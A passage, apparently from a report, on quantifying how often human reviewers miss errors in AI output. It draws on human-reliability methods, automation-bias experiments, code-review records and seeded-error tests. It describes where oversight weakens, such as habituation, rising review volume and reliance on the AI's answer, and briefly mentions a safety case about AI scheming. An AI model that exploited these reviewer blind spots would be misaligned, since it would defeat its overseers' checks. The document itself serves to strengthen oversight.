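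The examinations do not test THERP's checker values. Examiners graded individuals, so Gore and colleagues left out the ASEP values for a second person who checks the work. An operator failed a task if a colleague had to correct the operator's mistake. The data also covered only about half of the examinations scheduled in the period, and the analysts had little information about each plant's controls and displays. Operators expect trouble in an examination but may not on a quiet shift.

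Later work also concentrated on operators. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* documents two large studies that compared HRA predictions with how nuclear crews performed in simulated accidents.

The size of the gap for the 0.10 value is typical of these tests, but its direction is more worrying. ASEP overestimated failure among trained operators, most of all where its estimates were closest to 0.10, while THERP's 0.10 was lower than the miss rate in every experiment where people received wrong or incomplete output. Both results are plausible. The operators had emergency procedures to follow, and examiners chose only critical tasks that had a cue, such as an alarm. A reviewer of wrong AI output usually gets no cue, and the output may mislead her.

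The direction of the gap matters because overestimates and underestimates in a risk assessment can partly cancel. A nuclear plant's assessment includes many different human actions, so the total may be reasonable even if individual estimates are wrong. A safety case for AI review may use one miss probability for every output, in which case nothing would offset an error in that value. If an AI system produces 10,000 wrong outputs a year, a miss probability of 0.10 predicts that 1,000 will pass review. At the flight task's rate for unannounced events, 4,100 would pass each year.

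## Would trained reviewers at work do better than the people in the experiments?

Trained reviewers probably do better than the people in the experiments when they know the subject and have their own evidence to check against. Other conditions at work make them more likely to miss errors, and the sizes of most of these effects are unknown. An analyst therefore has no measured factor for adjusting the laboratory error rates downward for professionals.

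### Why the laboratory rates could be too high

The students in the simulated flight task earned course credit and had only two five-minute practice runs. They had to steer with a joystick while monitoring the gauges, and nobody came to harm if they missed one. A lawyer who reviews contract summaries has years of practice reading contracts, can give the document her full attention, and may lose a client if she misses a wrong notice period.

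Experimenters also tend to choose errors that will mislead people, such as the tempting wrong answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles. In ordinary use, an AI system makes some errors that a specialist can easily spot, such as putting the wrong party's name in the first line of a summary. A miss probability measured only on persuasive errors would be too high for such a system.

These objections are weaker for the experiments in which pilots, physicians and radiologists did work close to their own jobs, because these professionals also followed wrong advice. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias in both naive and expert participants. They also found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Competing work therefore probably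 raised the miss rate in the flight task, but a reviewer who answers messages between documents also has competing work.

### Why they could be too low

Wrong outputs were common in most of the experiments, but a good system at work may be wrong in 1% of outputs or fewer. Industrial inspectors did worst when defects were that rare.

Participants knew that researchers were watching, and many had just been warned that the aid could fail. At work, the warning may have come in a training course a year earlier, followed by months of correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite Jon McNeill, who tested Tesla's Autopilot driving system in 2016 while he was the company's president. He wrote that he became so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Few drivers could have had better access to information about the system's limits, although one anecdote can't establish a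 rate.

Reviewers may also have more and more material to check, because AI systems produce drafts and code faster than people can read them. No experiment described so far increased the workload over several months to see what reviewers would stop doing.

### Accountability

Organisations often require a named person to sign for each review, assuming that people check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, and this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This comparison was not part of the original design, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

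An experiment with 52 undergraduates gives some support for a real effect of accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, participants identified targets with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable. The experiment measured errors on the whole task, so it doesn't give a miss probability.

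Accountability probably lowers the miss probability, but by how much is unknown. The result for the pilots suggests that a signature line on a form may not be enough to lower it.

### Training with real failures

Professional training helps most if it includes failures of the system that the person will supervise. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students on the simulated life-support system and analysed the results of 23. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training. The experimenters told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

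In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the rates were 22% and 18%. One missed fault in the test therefore improved the first group's performance almost as much as the training had improved the second's.

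The training did not help participants catch wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test, 74% of all participants followed one, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by members of the same team found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more when the aid gave no diagnosis. Similarly, a reviewer trained on invented facts in AI-written summaries may become better at catching false statements but no better at noticing a missing penalty clause.

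Training of this kind lowers the miss probability, here by a factor of about four for the one kind of error where the size of the effect is known. The estimate is imprecise because 18% of the trained group is only two people. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their conclusion is compatible with a large reduction, because the trained students still missed some unannounced faults and most of them followed the wrong diagnosis.

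### Time to check

Many reviewers have more time than a participant whose gauge returns to normal after 10 seconds. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* tested people who used an automated aid to find targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but depending on an aid also makes people more likely to accept its errors.

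In a separate study, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid could reduce the harm time pressure did to people's decisions only if they made their own assessment before receiving the aid's advice. Even then, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. A reviewer who reads the AI system's answer first may therefore gain less from extra time than one who starts with the source document.

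More time should lower the miss probability, but these experiments don't show by how much in a document review. The physicians in the first ChatGPT trial did worse when some of the advice was wrong, even though they had more than 12 minutes per case.

### Rare errors and growing trust

If trust reduces checking, people should check less after a long run of correct output. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that students in the second process-control experiment had to pass a skills test before taking part, and that half of them then worked with the aid for two hours before the final wrong diagnosis.

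Students who had not yet seen the aid fail trusted it more as the first 90 minutes went on, but their checking did not decline over time. They opened 92% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 97.4% for students who had seen a failure at the start. The second group's trust recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but it never reached the first group's level.

This is evidence against a rapid decline in checking, but a two-hour session is a poor model of a year in the same job. The aid was also wrong at least once in 21 faults, far more often than a good AI system might be. Rarer errors and longer experience probably make reviewers more likely to miss an error, but nobody can calculate how much more likely from these results.

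Some evidence suggests that people's impression of the aid matters more than its actual record. In Skitka's flight task, everyone had the same aid, but participants who thought it gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). However, catching more wrong directives may have led participants to think there were many.

### Stein's account of slow review

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argues that reviewing safety documents differs from flying a plane or watching a control panel. In July 2026, he described nuclear reviewers who receive AI-written summaries, checks against regulations, and flags for possible problems. A technical review can take months and a licensing decision years, so the reviewers are rarely under acute time pressure.

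Stein sees two further advantages in this kind of work. Several groups review each application in turn, including staff specialists, managers and sometimes the public, so later reviewers can catch what earlier ones missed. Reviewers also have to justify their decisions in writing, which makes them engage with the evidence and lets others challenge their reasoning. He adds that a written record loses its value if it only repeats the AI system's reasoning.

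He expects slow review to create or worsen four other problems:

- *Habituation.* After months of reliable output, reviewers start to treat the AI system's silence as evidence that there is no problem.
- *Offloading.* Submissions are long and technical, so reviewers are tempted to accept the system's word that nothing is missing.
- *Loss of skill.* Staff who no longer do routine checks themselves become less able to recognise a wrong one.
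- *Diffused responsibility.* Each reviewer assumes that somebody else has verified the output.

The advantages Stein describes are conditional. Several layers of review help only if later reviewers look at the evidence for themselves, and the nurses' double checks show how little a second person may add. His evidence on diffused responsibility is also less direct than it appears, because it comes from teams in an experiment rather than specialists who work one after another, each for weeks.

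For habituation and loss of skill, he relies mainly on research in faster-paced settings. He says direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is limited because organisations have only begun to use AI in this way, and he presents his paper as an attempt to anticipate problems. The paper gives good reasons to expect the miss probability to change over time, but does not estimate the change.

The organisation reviewers work for may matter more than the pace of their work. Stein describes two incidents in 2003 in which operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. Their training had not sufficiently emphasised independent verification. Kahn and colleagues consider the Army's practice biased towards the system, and the US Navy's use of its AEGIS combat system biased towards human judgement.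 Both groups were trained professionals, so trained reviewers at work don't all perform equally well.

### A field case in which the errors became known

The best field evidence that professionals can override a faulty system comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a statistical tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

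A software fault then caused the tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with those that the tool should have shown. They found that workers had responded differently to wrong scores, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong:

- Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that it had marked by mistake.
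- When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases with a score that was too low, compared with about 30% of the others.
- Among cases that the tool should have marked as mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score it displayed, even if the score was more than 12 points too low.

The last result suggests that overly low scores caused few, if any, extra omission errors in the most serious cases. This is much better than the result in the flight task, where students missed far more unannounced events with the aid than without it.

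The 57% resembles the laboratory rates for following wrong advice, but it isn't a miss probability, because a family whose true score was just below the threshold might still have needed an investigation. Workers investigated about 45% of cases overall, both before and after the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues also define a wrong score as one that differs from the tool's intended calculation, which could itself misjudge a family.

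Several conditions helped these workers. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had processed them wrongly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Stein raises the same concern about lost skill, though in a different setting. The tool also showed only a number, without the persuasive reasons that a language model can add to a wrong answer.

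The case supports the view that laboratory error rates are too high for experienced people with independent evidence. It is less informative about reviewers who lack experience or independent evidence.

### What happened to code review as output doubled

Software companies keep detailed records of reviews. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before the company merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

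The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
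| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She can read code carefully and still have no comments, so these approvals don't prove that she missed anything. But we would expect this pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and more code to review.

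Skipped reviews alone could greatly increase the share of defects that human review misses. If a completed review misses 10% of defects, as THERP's value for a routine check implies, and defects are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, the probability of missing a defect would rise from 0.20 (0.11 + 0.89 × 0.10) to 0.39 (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.10). The increase would be smaller if the company skipped human review mainly for safe changes, and the automated reviewers may have caught some of the defects that people no longer looked for.

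The decline was not specific to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review, and after the goal was announced they received about 9% more human comments. At least in this company, the rising volume therefore explains the decline better than misplaced trust in AI-written code does.

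Other records give a mixed picture:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a review by another person, and the typical rate for those with such traces was 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat the code.
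- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's. Yet the requests from four of the five agents drew more comments, which suggests closer attention.

All these studies count reviews, comments or days. None of them counts the defects that reviewers missed.

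### Why logs of accepted output don't reveal the miss probability

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were merged stayed almost flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The results therefore don't establish that reviewers were catching errors as well as before.

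A log of approvals and rejections gives one number, the share of outputs that reviewers rejected. That share depends on three unknown quantities:

**share rejected = P(output wrong) × (1 − miss probability) + P(output right) × P(reviewer rejects a right output)**

Many combinations produce the same log. In these invented cases, reviewers reject 50 of 1,000 outputs and accept the other 950:

| Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Miss probability |
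|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 |

Override logs have the same weakness, because an override may correct an error, introduce one, or reflect a reviewer's preference for different wording. The child-welfare records were more informative only because someone could later recalculate the scores.

Reversals and later fixes add information only about missed errors that somebody later discovered. Their rate also depends on both the quality of the code and the quality of the review. Suppose 10% of changes used to contain a defect and reviewers missed 20% of those, so 2% of all changes were defective and accepted. If AI tools cut the share with defects to 5% while hurried reviewers began to miss 40%, 2% of all changes would still be defective and accepted. The rate of reversals could therefore stay the same even though the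 miss probability had doubled.

Stein recommends tracking how often reviewers modify AI output, because a falling rate may be an early sign of automation bias. A falling rate may equally mean that the AI system has improved. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to check independently which accepted outputs were wrong.

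## What value should an analyst use for human review of AI output?

An analyst should use a miss probability measured by testing the organisation's own reviewers on the kinds of error the AI system makes. Until such a test has been done, if reviewers only read the AI system's answer and judge whether it sounds right, a value of about 0.5 is easier to defend than THERP's 0.10. A lower value should be justified by how the review works, for example if reviewers compare the answer with a separate source.

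### A safety case with 200 errors a year

Suppose an AI system summarises 10,000 contracts a year, 2% of the summaries are wrong, and one person reviews each summary before anybody relies on it. The reviewers face 200 wrong summaries a year, and the number they pass depends on the miss probability:

| Miss probability | Comparable value | Wrong summaries passed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | THERP, hands-on check | 2 |
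| 0.10 | THERP, routine check with a list | 20 |
| 0.40 | Flight task, unannounced events (0.41) | 80 |
| 0.65 | Flight task, wrong directives | 130 |

If the organisation can tolerate 20 wrong summaries a year, one review is enough only if the probability that the reviewer misses an error is 0.10 or below. For one review to be enough at 0.40, no more than 0.5% of the AI system's summaries could be wrong (20 ÷ (10,000 × 0.40)).

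The analyst also needs evidence for the 2% error rate, because refining the miss probability does not reduce the uncertainty in that rate. If the 2% comes from an audit that found 10 wrong summaries in 500, the 95% interval is about 1.1% to 3.6%, or roughly 110 to 360 errors a year.

A safety case should therefore give its result for several values. For example, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for the US food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI system flags, then repeats the calculation with 60% and 100%. At 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if people review only the flagged cases. The result is also 17 if reviewers stay at 80% but the AI system detects 60% of the detectable errors instead of 80%. The two results match because either change leaves 48% of the detectable errors corrected (0.8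 × 0.6).

### Why a second reviewer does not bring the value down to 0.01

If the organisation adds a second reviewer, that person is more likely to miss errors that the first missed than other errors, because both read the same summary and whatever misled the first reviewer is still in it. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.10 leaves this out and gives only 2 missed errors a year. With THERP's 0.5 for a second checker, 10 errors a year pass both reviewers. With SPAR-H's minimum level of dependence, about 5 do.

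The multiplication fails even if the two reviewers never influence each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 180 of the 200 errors are easy, with a miss probability of 0.02, and 20 are hard, with a miss probability of 0.82. One reviewer passes 20 errors on average, which is the 0.10 in the safety case. Two reviewers working separately pass 13.5, nearly all of them hard. In general,

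**P(both miss) = m² + V**

where *m* is the average miss probability and *V* is its variance from one error to another. Here *m*² is 0.01 and *V* is 0.058. The second reviewer removes about a third of the remaining errors instead of nine tenths.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the best argument for multiplying the human and AI miss probabilities. If a person working alone finds 80% of hazards and an AI system finds 70%, the probability that both miss a hazard is 0.06 (0.20 × 0.30) when their errors are independent, and 0.20 when the AI system misses everything the person misses. The argument depends on weakly correlated errors, and the benefit is greatest when the AI system audits in parallel instead of replacing the person's search. In an ordinary review of AI output, the person doesn't do a separate search, so an analyst can't use 0.06 for it.

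### Five ways to choose a value

| Option | Miss probability | Wrong summaries passed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| THERP's routine check, unadjusted | 0.10 | 20 |
| THERP with high dependence | 0.55 | 110 |
| HEART, types E to C, with the two conditions in the earlier example | 0.095 to 0.76 | 19 to 152 |
| A rate from a similar experiment | 0.12 to 0.80 | 24 to 160 |
| A local seeded-error test, with 14 of 40 errors missed | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.50) | 70 (44 to 100) |

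THERP's value of 0.10 has the advantage that the analyst can't adjust it. But it is too low for reviews that require judgment, so an analyst should use it only when the reviewer compares listed items with the source, as the nurses did with the pump settings.

*THERP with high dependence* reflects how most review of AI output works, since the reviewer begins with the answer she is meant to check. However, the equation can't give a value below 0.5. Halving reviewers' independent miss probability from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the estimate only from 0.55 to 0.525, so it is of little use for comparing reviewers. Too high a value can also do harm, because managers who read that reviewers miss 110 errors in 200 may drop the review, although it would still stop the other 90.

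*HEART* requires the analyst to state what is wrong with the review, and so what to improve. But the eightfold range in the table comes entirely from the choice of task type, and an analyst who wants to get 20 errors can do so by calling the work routine. Each condition should therefore be supported by evidence, such as records showing that reviewers seldom open the contract. It would also help if two analysts chose the task type separately, before either calculated the result, and the safety case included both.

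*A rate from an experiment* at least describes what people did. For the contract summaries, an analyst could argue for the 0.12 for people correcting speech-recognition notes or the estimated 0.38 for physicians given planted errors, which is three times as high. To choose, the analyst can ask whether participants saw the answer before forming their own, whether they had a source to check, how common errors were, and whether the errors were false statements or omissions. If no experiment matches on all four, using two that bracket the case is better than using one.

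*A local test* avoids most of these arguments because it uses the organisation's own people, documents and workload. It takes time, and its result depends on how well the planted errors imitate real ones.

### Misleading information in SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA

Unlike THERP's checker table, two later HRA methods have values for people who receive misleading information. In SPAR-H, a missing or misleading interface multiplies the error probability by 50, which gives 0.05 for a simple action and 0.5 for a task that involves diagnosis. At 0.5, reviewers would pass 100 of the 200 errors.

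Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, explain where the multiplier of 50 comes from. THERP has no such level, so SPAR-H's developers took the worst value they could find in it for an interface under normal conditions, which was 0.05 for operating a control whose design goes against strong expectations. This is 50 times SPAR-H's nominal value for an action, and the method applies the same multiplier to diagnosis. The 0.5 for a misled reviewer is therefore extrapolated from people working a badly designed control. Boring and Blackman also caution that the conditions in SPAR-H may not act independently or have effects that multiply.

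The second method is more detailed. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, divides a task into functions such as detecting information, understanding it and deciding what to do. Each function has its own error probability, and the task fails if any of them fails. For unreliable information, understanding and deciding have the same values:

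| State of the information | Value for each function | Either function fails | Errors passed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source could be temporarily unreliable, and people know it | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4 |
| The source could be unreliable and people will probably recognise this, or key information conflicts | 0.05 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Key information is highly uncertain | 0.1 | 0.19 | 38 |
| Key information is misleading or inaccurate | 0.3 | 0.51 | 102 |

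The 0.51 is 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3). A summary with the wrong notice period contains inaccurate key information, so the last row applies. An analyst who called the information reliable because 98% of the summaries are right would use the method's lowest value of 0.001 for each function and predict less than one missed error a year. This is the same mistake as using HEART's type H for a missed error.

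Other factors multiply these values. If the procedure doesn't tell reviewers to seek confirming data when data may mislead, the factor is 30 for both functions. For reviewers who know that the source may be unreliable, this raises the value for each function from 0.01 to 0.3 and the overall value from 0.02 to 0.51. By this calculation, one line of guidance would prevent 98 missed errors a year. The simulated flight task gives reason to doubt this, because telling participants that they must verify directives made no significant difference. An analyst should credit the guidance only if there is evidence that reviewers follow it.

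Detection matters more for a missing penalty clause. The error probability is 0.05 if people have to search for the information without an alarm or instruction pointing to it, and 0.7, 14 times higher, if they are also inadequately trained on how their information sources can fail. Where peer-checking is absent or ineffective, the method also multiplies the detection value by 10, but the values for understanding and deciding by only 1.1. NRC uses 1.1 as a placeholder when studies indicate a harmful effect without measuring it, so the method has no measured basis for crediting a second reviewer who judges whether an argument is sound.

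IDHEAS-ECA draws on more data than the older methods, and the NRC considers it feasible to use outside the nuclear industry. NRC staff name dependence and errors of commission among the main gaps in the data, and these are the areas where a reviewer of AI output would need data most. Another NRC project examined the technical basis for how the method combines its factors.

For reviewers reading a plausible wrong answer, 0.5 is a reasonable placeholder because it lies within the range of the experiments and three methods can support a similar value. SPAR-H gives 0.5, IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.51 and THERP gives 0.55 at high dependence. These values describe different things, and their agreement is partly accidental, but an analyst who used 0.10 would have to explain why all three methods can support a value about five times as high.

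### What recent HRA papers propose for AI advice

None of the recent papers described here gives a measured miss probability for people who receive AI advice. They propose how to structure the analysis.

*Report 5*, an online summary of HRA for AI-assisted nuclear operations, adds two branch points to the event tree: whether the AI recommendation is correct, and whether the operator follows or overrides it. According to the summary, SPAR-H's dependence model needs an extension because the operator's response depends on both an earlier action and the AI recommendation. IDHEAS-ECA needs less change because it can treat automation bias as a failure of decisionmaking and alert fatigue as a failure of detection. The summary reports that the factors for AI reliability and automation bias dominate the uncertainty, but all its values are illustrative. It also reports that no data from nuclear tests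 of AI were known as of April 2026.

It also covers ATHEANA, a method in which analysts look for circumstances that make a wrong action appear right. This is useful even without probabilities. For the contract summaries, one such circumstance might be an amended contract in which the old notice period still appears on page 3. An average miss probability would not show such cases.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether analysts can treat the person and the AI system separately or must treat them as one. He applies the usual safety requirements whatever the technology. An AI system that is right 94% of the time may be good enough for some purposes, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. One solution he discusses is to confine the AI system and base the safety claim on conventional systems that work in parallel. In an office, that could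 mean that no contract ends automatically because of an AI summary, so the safety case depends less on the reviewer.

An accident can show what such an analysis has to include. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri apply a newer HRA method to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. A faulty sensor led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The airline had not bought the optional indicator that shows when the two sensors disagree. Jafarli and Al-Douri calculate probabilities for the crew's errors but leave the failure modes and error probabilities of AI systems to future work.

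*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the safety case does not adequately specify, in operational terms, what human oversight consists of. It adds that AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically review. Before choosing a value, an analyst should therefore write down who reviews the output, what they compare it with, how long they have, and what happens when they disagree with the AI system.

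### Running a seeded-error test

For the contract summaries, a test could work like this:

1. Specialists check a sample of past summaries in full against the contracts and collect those that are wrong.
2. The organisation places 40 such summaries, with their contracts, in the reviewers' normal queue.
3. It records which ones the reviewers correct or reject for the right reason.
4. It withdraws every planted summary that a reviewer approves, before anybody relies on it.

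If reviewers miss 14 of the 40, the estimated miss probability is 35%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 50%. THERP's 0.10 is well below that interval. At 35%, the reviewers pass 70 of the 200 real errors each year.

The interval is valid only if the 40 results are independent. If four reviewers face ten errors each and differ in skill, the test gives less information than 40 independent results would. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, the effective number of errors is 40 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 21, and the interval widens to about 18% to 56%.

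An analyst who does not want to discard the handbook value because of one small test can combine the two using Bayesian statistics. She expresses her view before the test as a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of earlier misses and catches. Beta(1, 9) is equivalent to having seen one miss and nine catches, so its mean is 0.10. Adding the 14 misses and 26 catches from the test gives Beta(15, 35), with a mean of 0.30 (15 ÷ 50) and a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.43.

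The result depends on how much weight the analyst gives to the handbook:

| View before the test | Equivalent earlier errors | After the test | Mean | Errors passed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | Beta(15, 27) | 0.36 | 71 |
| THERP's 0.10, held lightly, Beta(1, 9) | 10 | Beta(15, 35) | 0.30 | 60 |
| THERP's 0.10, held firmly, Beta(10, 90) | 100 | Beta(24, 116) | 0.17 | 34 |

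The last row would be hard to defend because it gives an extrapolated value the weight of 100 comparable observed reviews. Even Beta(1, 9) is more optimistic than THERP about the chance that the miss probability is above 0.5. That chance is only 0.2% under Beta(1, 9), while THERP's upper bound of 0.5 implies about 5%.

### How much evidence a low value takes

A reviewer must catch all of 29 planted errors to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that their miss probability is 0.10 or lower, because a reviewer with a miss probability of exactly 0.10 would catch 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). A claim of 0.01 requires catching all of 299 planted errors, which is more errors than the AI system makes in a year. If planted errors made up 2% of the test material, the reviewer would have to check 1,450 summaries for the first claim and 14,950 for the second.

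Good reviewers will often fail such a test. A reviewer with a miss probability of 0.05, half the claimed value, has a 23% chance of catching all 29 errors. The organisation can allow one miss if it plants 46 errors, or two if it plants 61, but it has to choose how many to plant beforehand. If it repeats the 29-error test until the reviewers pass, a pass no longer gives 95% confidence. Reviewers with a miss probability of exactly 0.10 would have a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

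### Planted errors and reviewers who know about them

Planted errors should be real errors from the AI system, because people who invent errors tend to invent the kind they can imagine. But a collection of real errors is still not fully representative, since it contains only errors the specialists found. If the specialists also missed the hardest errors, the test will underestimate the probability that a reviewer misses an error.

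The miss probability also depends on the mix of errors, and the analyst can correct for this by reporting each kind separately. Suppose the 40 planted errors were 20 false statements, of which reviewers missed 4, and 20 omissions, of which they missed 10. The miss probabilities are then 0.20 and 0.50. If 70% of the system's real errors are omissions, the safety case should use 0.41 (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.50) instead of the overall test result of 0.35, and 82 of 200 errors pass review. The organisation should repeat the test when it changes the AI system, because the new version may make different errors.

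Reviewers who know that a test is under way will probably look harder. An unannounced test avoids this but may damage their trust in the organisation, and it works only once if they talk to each other. Planting too many errors also makes reviewers look harder, because they stop expecting the summaries to be right. Adding 40 wrong summaries to the year's 10,000 has little of this effect, since it raises the share of wrong ones only from 2% to 2.4%.

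A third possibility is to plant errors permanently and tell reviewers that some will always be there. The alertness this produces is then part of normal work, so the measured value applies to normal work. Bye suggests a similar approach for control rooms, which he calls a wild idea, in which operators get good and bad AI advice in random order so that they stay active. In a control room, bad advice could cause an accident before anyone withdrew it. The approach is safer in an office where a summary containing a planted error can wait a day before anyone uses it.

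### Review designs that could justify a lower value

Several of the experiments measured how much a change in the review, or in the reviewers' preparation, reduced missed errors:

| Change | Kind of error | Missed without it | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist that names the two items to compare | Wrong patient | 85% | 20% |
| Training in which the aid failed to announce faults | Unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
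| One earlier wrong diagnosis from the aid | Wrong diagnosis | 20% | 5% |
| Training about automation bias | Wrong directive | 64% | 43% |
| Second nurse who checks separately | Medication error | 34% | 22% |

These effects may not carry over to other kinds of error, and an analyst should not multiply them together. Doing so would reduce a miss probability of 0.35 to about 0.002, or less than one missed error a year. No experiment with wrong advice has found a miss probability close to that low.

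Having reviewers check against a separate source is the easiest change to defend. In THERP's terms, it could lower a reviewer's dependence from high to moderate and reduce missed errors from 110 a year to 46. The analyst needs evidence that reviewers use the source, and a record that they opened it is not enough. It is better to have the reviewer enter the notice period and the page number from the contract before she sees the summary.

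That arrangement also makes her judge before she sees the AI system's answer. The direct evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites an experiment on "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept AI advice. According to the experiment's title, they can reduce overreliance. But the students who argued with a chatbot had all answered first, and most of those who had been right but unsure still changed their answers. A test of the design also has to count the right answers that reviewers reject.

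For questions with a definite answer, the organisation can withhold the AI system's answer from the reviewer entirely. She works from the contract, and a program compares the two results. If she is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the AI system, at most 20 of the 200 errors pass, and only where both make the same mistake. This creates a lot of extra work, because she will also disagree with about 980 of the 9,800 right answers, and somebody has to settle those cases along with at least 180 real errors. That person sees the AI system's answer, so dependence returns at this step unless he also goes back to the contract.

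The organisation should test any design before claiming the lower value, but small tests are poor at detecting improvements. Suppose reviewers missed 14 of 40 planted errors before the change and 6 of 40 after it. The fall from 35% to 15% is only about twice its standard error. Even if the true improvement were that large, a test with 40 errors before the change and 40 after it would fail to detect it nearly half the time.
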